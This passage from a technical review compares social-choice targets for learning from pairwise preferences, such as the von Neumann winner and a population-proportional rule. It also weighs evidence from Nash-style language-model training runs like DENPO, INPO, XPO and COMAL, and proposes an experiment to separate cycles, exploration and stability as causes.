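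The equilibrium isn't obviously the right outcome in this case, because D is the favourite of 45% of people, while each of the others is the favourite of only about 18%.

### Answers in proportion to their supporters

Kim and colleagues start from exactly this kind of complaint. They group people by their favourite response and ask that each group's favourite appear at least roughly in proportion to the group's size. The equilibrium can ignore group size even among the responses it uses. Take 14 voters with these rankings:

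| Ranking | Voters | Share of voters | Equilibrium weight of their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 36% | 14% |
| B, C, A | 3 | 21% | 29% |
| C, A, B | 6 | 43% | 57% |

This is a weaker version of the running example. Its margins are in the same proportions, so it has the same equilibrium. A has more supporters than B but gets half as much weight.

Random dictatorship would be perfectly proportional, but a learner can't carry it out from pairwise comparisons. If half the voters rank A-B-C and half rank C-B-A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank B-A-C and half rank C-A-B. The two populations produce the same pairwise comparison matrix, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and A is nobody's favourite in the second.

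Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits on the size of each group:

1. For each response i, find its lowest win rate against any other response, u(i).
2. Everyone whose favourite is i prefers it in every comparison, so i's supporters can't make up more than a share u(i) of the population.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to its u(i).

For the 14 voters, the limits are 5/14, 3/14 and 6/14, which are the true shares, so the policy is exactly proportional. In the running example, the limits are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. These add up to only 0.8, so there are no true shares for the rule to approximate, but it still produces a policy, which gives A 37.5% of the time, B 12.5% and C 50%.

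The rule satisfies four axioms. It is monotonic. It is Pareto efficient, so it favours a response over any other that everyone likes less. It satisfies population-proportional alignment, which means that each group's favourite gets a probability of at least the group's share divided by the sum of the limits. It also bounds manipulation, so a group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its other preferences.

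The proportionality guarantee becomes very weak when there are many responses. If 1,000 responses are about equally popular, the limits are each close to one half and add up to about 500, so a group with 20% of the population is guaranteed only 0.04% of the answers. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee a fraction above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. The rule is also sensitive to duplicates. Adding an exact copy of A to the running example would raise A's total from 37.5% to about 55%.

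Proportionality also conflicts with choosing the Condorcet winner. When 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, choosing the Condorcet winner means always giving the first answer, while proportionality requires sometimes giving the second. Kim and colleagues use an adjustable parameter c to move between the two, multiplying each u(i) by exp(c · u(i)). At c = 0 this is the proportional rule. As c grows, it approaches a policy that always gives the response with the highest u(i), which is also what the Stackelberg Leader gives.

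A test of the dial used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional rule's choices beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 77% for Nash learning and 78% for RLHF. But the proportional rule gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while the other two methods gave nothing to some films that had supporters.

### The targets side by side

For the running example, without KL penalties:

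| Target | What the model answers | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Borda winner | always A | Doing well on average matters most, and big wins can make up for defeats |
| Copeland winner | any of the three (a tie) | Beating many rivals matters, but the margins don't |
| Von Neumann winner | A 14%, B 29%, C 57% | No alternative should win more than half the time against the policy |
| Stackelberg solution | C, then B if asked again | The first answer should have the mildest worst defeat, and users can ask for another |
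| Population-proportional rule | A 37.5%, B 12.5%, C 50% | Every group's favourite should appear roughly as often as the group's size warrants |
| Highest average utility | the matrix doesn't determine it | Strength of feeling counts |

Someone who thinks the cycle is noise would add a seventh row and delete B's narrow win over C, which would make C the best answer.

More comparisons of the same kind can't show which row is right, because the rows give different answers even when the matrix is known exactly. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Copeland, von Neumann and Stackelberg targets all select it, even if there are cycles among the other options. The Borda winner and the proportional rule can still differ from it, so a developer who prefers either of those is rejecting majority rule in general, not just choosing a way to break cycles.

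## What training runs on language models show

Methods that seek a Nash equilibrium often beat reward-based ones at training language models. Most of these runs took their training preferences from a scalar reward model, which can't produce cycles, so the methods' handling of cycles probably doesn't explain their advantage in those runs.

### Feedback without cycles

The response with the top score beats all the others, whether the higher score wins every time or only with a probability that depends on the gap. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy and the reward-maximising policy therefore both always give that response. A Nash method may reach that policy faster or more reliably, but its ability to handle cycles can't help, because these preferences contain none.

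Whole models can still form a cycle under such feedback. Suppose each of three models gives three equally likely answers, with scores of 2, 4 and 9 for the first model, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. But a model that always gave the answer with a score of 9 would beat all three, so the learner still has a best answer to find.

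| Source | Methods compared | Source of training preferences | Can answers form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | DENPO, INPO, XPO | a Skywork reward model | no |
| Li and colleagues | GEB, DPO, XPO, SELM, VPO | a reward model | no |
| Wu and colleagues | MNPO, INPO, SPPO, DPO, SimPO | one reward model per policy | no |
| Liu and colleagues | COMAL, INPO, IPO, DPO | a pairwise preference model | yes |
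| Huang and colleagues | SPPO with three preference models | a reward model or a more general model | only with the general models |

### DENPO, INPO and XPO on the same prompts

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations of 20,000 prompts each, and repeated every run three times. DENPO, their practical version of ENPO, keeps the term that holds each policy close to the last one and simplifies the search for an explorer. Its explorer approximately maximises

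average of log(π_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y)) under the explorer − b · KL(explorer ‖ π_{t−1})

where π_t is the newest policy and b is a constant. The solution is proportional to π_{t−1}(y) · (π_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y))^(1/b). At b = 1/2, for example, a response whose probability doubled in the last update gets four times its old weight, before rescaling. The explorer therefore exaggerates the latest change. Unlike ENPO's explorer, it doesn't look for responses on which the data leave the most doubt.

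The first two columns give win rates on AlpacaEval 2 under two judges, after a correction for answer length. The last column gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| | GPT-4o-mini judge | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step | 53.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO, eight times the step | 30.2% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
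| DENPO, default step | 52.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, eight times the step | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.1% |

A Skywork reward model supplied the training preferences, so handling cycles can't explain any of these gaps. Better exploration doesn't obviously explain them either. At the default step size, DENPO scores slightly below INPO on all three measures. DENPO's advantage appears at larger step sizes, where it keeps improving while INPO's performance collapses. That looks more like a gain in stability than better exploration.

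The evidence for that reading is confounded, however. At the two largest step sizes, Nan and colleagues also lowered the KL weight, to a half and then a quarter of its default of 0.0025, and exploration should matter most when the KL weight is small. At twice the default step, with the KL weight unchanged, DENPO led INPO by only 0.5 points under GPT-4o-mini but by 4.5 on Arena-Hard. They also didn't test the explorer and the stabilising term separately.

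The methods also differed in their training data. INPO generated eight answers per prompt, picked pairs through a tournament and kept the 70% with the largest reward gaps. DENPO used every prompt and compared one answer from the learner and one from the explorer with four fresh answers, which gives a less noisy estimate of each win rate than a single comparison. DENPO also took 311 optimiser steps per iteration, compared with 109 for INPO, although some of DENPO's steps trained the explorer.

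Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain DENPO's lead. In one of the three repeats, Nan and colleagues continued INPO for six iterations, which used about as many GPU-hours as three iterations of DENPO. INPO's score under GPT-4o-mini fell to 45.6%, compared with 57.9% for DENPO. INPO's best checkpoint scored 54.0%.

In the worst case of Nan and colleagues' theorem on exploration, INPO with a KL weight of 0.0025 can stay stuck for longer than any real run could last. Yet INPO's default run, which used that weight, gained 19 points over the starting model in three iterations. Useful improvements on these prompts must be far easier to find than the rare response in the theorem's worst case.

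### A Nash method can help without cycles

An experiment on image generators isolates one reason Nash methods might do better. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapted INPO to Stable Diffusion. Each update keeps the new model close to a blend of the original model and the latest one. If the blend contains only the original model, the method is the same as online DPO.

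For each prompt, five scoring models ranked eight images, and the images with the best and worst average ranks formed the training pair. Average ranks always put the images in a consistent order, even when the scorers' majority preferences form a cycle. Using an even blend instead of the original model alone raised the average win rate over the untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 74.8% to 78.5%. The same scorers labeled the training data and evaluated the results. The labels had no cycles, so the gain must have come from the way the updates work.

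Hu and colleagues also point out that INPO's squared loss assumes that each response wins as often as its preference probability implies. In practice, developers often label the higher-scoring response as the winner every time. When Hu and colleagues used the squared loss on such labels instead of a logistic one, performance fell substantially. For instance, the win rate on a measure of how well the image matches the prompt fell from 60.3% to 54.8%. So one method may beat another simply because the other method's loss doesn't match the labels.

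### What exploration bonuses add

Xie and colleagues' own test of XPO in 2024 was preliminary, and found that it needed less data than versions of DPO without deliberate exploration. The later comparison by Li and colleagues is less encouraging. They trained two models for three iterations with feedback from a reward model, and measured how often each trained model beat its starting point on held-out prompts:

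| | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

XPO and the other two older methods each beat DPO on one model and lose to it on the other. GEB beats DPO more consistently, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, but each version of GEB has a bonus weight to tune, which DPO doesn't have. On AlpacaEval 2, the three versions of GEB scored 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9%, compared with 25.7% for DPO.

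Li and colleagues had proved that the bare bonus is useless under the usual KL penalty, and in training its scores exactly matched DPO's, as expected. GEB did make the models sample responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but the text became barely more varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 84.2% to at most 84.5%.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence for exploration, because it concentrates on prompts where good answers are harder to find. They started with 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, which left about 12,000. They then trained the model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, using a program to check correctness. These labels can't form a cycle either. The scores below are the percentages of test problems that the trained model solved at least once in 16 attempts:

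| | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| GEB, three versions | 92.8–93.0% | 64.6–65.8% | 28.2–29.5% |

The gain on OlympiadBench is the most convincing. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to fewer than two. The training problems weren't as hard as the filter suggests, because a model that solves a problem 30% of the time still has a 49% chance of failing it twice in a row. Exploration seems to help with moderately rare answers, but these are far more common than the one-in-billions cases in the theory. The test doesn't include XPO, SELM or VPO, so it doesn't show whether GEB's new bonuses are better than the old ones.

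### More opponents, same kind of feedback

Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it with Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) for three iterations. The main version plays against a mixture of its own past policies and gets its feedback from one reward model, ArmoRM. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the results were:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
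| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SimPO | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that MNPO does better partly because it can accommodate non-transitive preferences. Their experiment can't support this, since ArmoRM's preferences are transitive. MNPO may instead do better because averaging over past policies makes the updates steadier. Wu and colleagues also highlight that MNPO was the only one of these methods to score above zero on the 2024 AIME, but its score of 3.33% is one problem out of 30.

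A second version trains three policies together, each with its own reward model. It scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2. The majority preferences of three reward models can form a cycle, but each policy in this experiment is trained on labels from only one reward model, for which there is always a best answer.

### Feedback that could contain cycles

COMAL's training run is different because its feedback came from a pairwise preference model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations of about 10,000 prompts, or seven passes through the data. They then took the best checkpoint from each method and had the same preference model compare them on 805 test prompts. COMAL's win rates were:

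| Opponent | COMAL's win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% |
| DPO | 70.6% |
| IPO | 68.8% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% |
| INPO, smaller steps | 55.2% |
| INPO, larger steps | 51.3% |

The last result is well within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. COMAL and the larger-step version of INPO were identical for the first two passes. COMAL then moved its reference policy and cut its step size to a fifth, so its later improvement could come from either change.

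Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, then fell behind as its answers rapidly grew longer. This growth looks more like steady drift than the circling that theory predicts when preferences are cyclic. Comparing checkpoints from the same run could reveal circling if a later checkpoint loses to a much earlier one.

A preference model that can form cycles doesn't necessarily do so, and the training procedure may hide any cycles it does form. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues sampled five answers, compared every pair, and trained only on the best against the worst. Suppose a sample contains one each of A, B and C from the running example. If the answers are ranked by average win rate, A comes first and B last. Training then uses A's win over B and leaves out C's win over A.

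Huang and colleagues designed a more direct test that changed only the preference model and kept the training algorithm, SPPO, the same. With preference models built on Gemma-2B, the trained policies scored 40.9% on Arena-Hard with Bradley-Terry feedback and 42.1% with the general preference model. The best result, 46.8%, came from their hybrid model with a modified algorithm called DSPPO.

DSPPO changes the weights of the hybrid model's reward and cyclic parts over time. In round t, with the setting Huang and colleagues used, it multiplies the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t:

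| Round | Weight on reward part | Weight on cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The most successful run gave zero weight to the cyclic part in the first round and less than half its normal weight after that. On AlpacaEval 2, this schedule scored 1.75 points higher than the same hybrid model with fixed weights. Huang and colleagues see the schedule as a curriculum that teaches general quality first and finer distinctions later. The cyclic part may instead be mostly noise, so that the policy does better with less of it. A run with the cyclic part at zero throughout would help distinguish these explanations.

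The hybrid model scored slightly better on RewardBench 2, so more accurate feedback may also explain the results. Such feedback would improve training whether or not people's preferences form cycles.

### Why benchmark scores can't settle it

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates against a fixed baseline, which is the wrong test of an equilibrium. If the baseline in the running example always answers B, a policy that always answers A wins 90% of the time, while the von Neumann winner wins 50%. Against any baseline, some fixed answer does at least as well as the equilibrium. A method that handles a cycle perfectly can therefore score lower on these benchmarks than one that ignores the cycle, so a higher score is not evidence that a method handles cycles.

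Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, forms few strict cycles, but that its ranking of models depends on the baseline. Their figures don't cover GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini. In Nan and colleagues' results, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo put the nine trained settings in almost the same order, with only two near-ties swapping places. This suggests that the order doesn't depend much on which of these two judges is used, but a different baseline could still change it.

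Liu and colleagues' results contain a possible example. The smaller-step version of INPO had the highest win rate against the starting model, 77.0% to COMAL's 74.5%, but COMAL beat that version of INPO in 55.2% of direct comparisons. The 2.5-point gap is small enough to be chance, but ranking the two by win rate against the starting model would still put INPO first, while the direct comparison favors COMAL.

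### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out why a Nash method does better, researchers would need to vary exploration, stability and cycles independently. To vary cycles, they could score answers with five reward models and label the preferred answer in each pair by either majority vote or average score. Only majority vote can produce cycles. The two sets of labels should still agree on most pairs because they come from the same five models.

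Pásztor and colleagues found cycles on many prompts when they combined five reward models by majority vote, but a prompt with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer. Before training, researchers should sample about 20 answers per prompt, compare all 190 pairs, and record which prompts have no Condorcet winner. They should repeat this during training because the policy's answers change.

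They could then train five methods under each condition: XPO, INPO, and INPO with DENPO's explorer, its stabilising term, or both. All should use the same KL weight, number of comparisons and rule for choosing pairs, and each should be run at several step sizes. The pair rule should not keep only the best and worst answers, since this can hide a cycle.

The main measure should be how often the strongest opponent beats the final policy under the training labels. Finding that opponent means training a new policy specifically to beat each final one. Each possible cause predicts a different pattern:

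| Cause of the improvement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Handling cycles | INPO's lead over XPO is larger with majority labels, mainly on prompts with no Condorcet winner |
| Better exploration | The explorer helps with both kinds of label, mainly where the starting model rarely gives good answers |
| More stable updates | The stabilising term helps with both kinds of label, mainly at large step sizes |

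With three step sizes and three repeats, this comes to 90 runs. If each run uses about 48 GPU-hours for three iterations, as DENPO did, they would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours, or a little over three weeks on one machine with eight H100s, not counting the extra judging and the trained opponents. Some runs should be much longer. A policy has to change its most likely answer three times to complete a three-way cycle, so three iterations are too few to tell circling from ordinary improvement.
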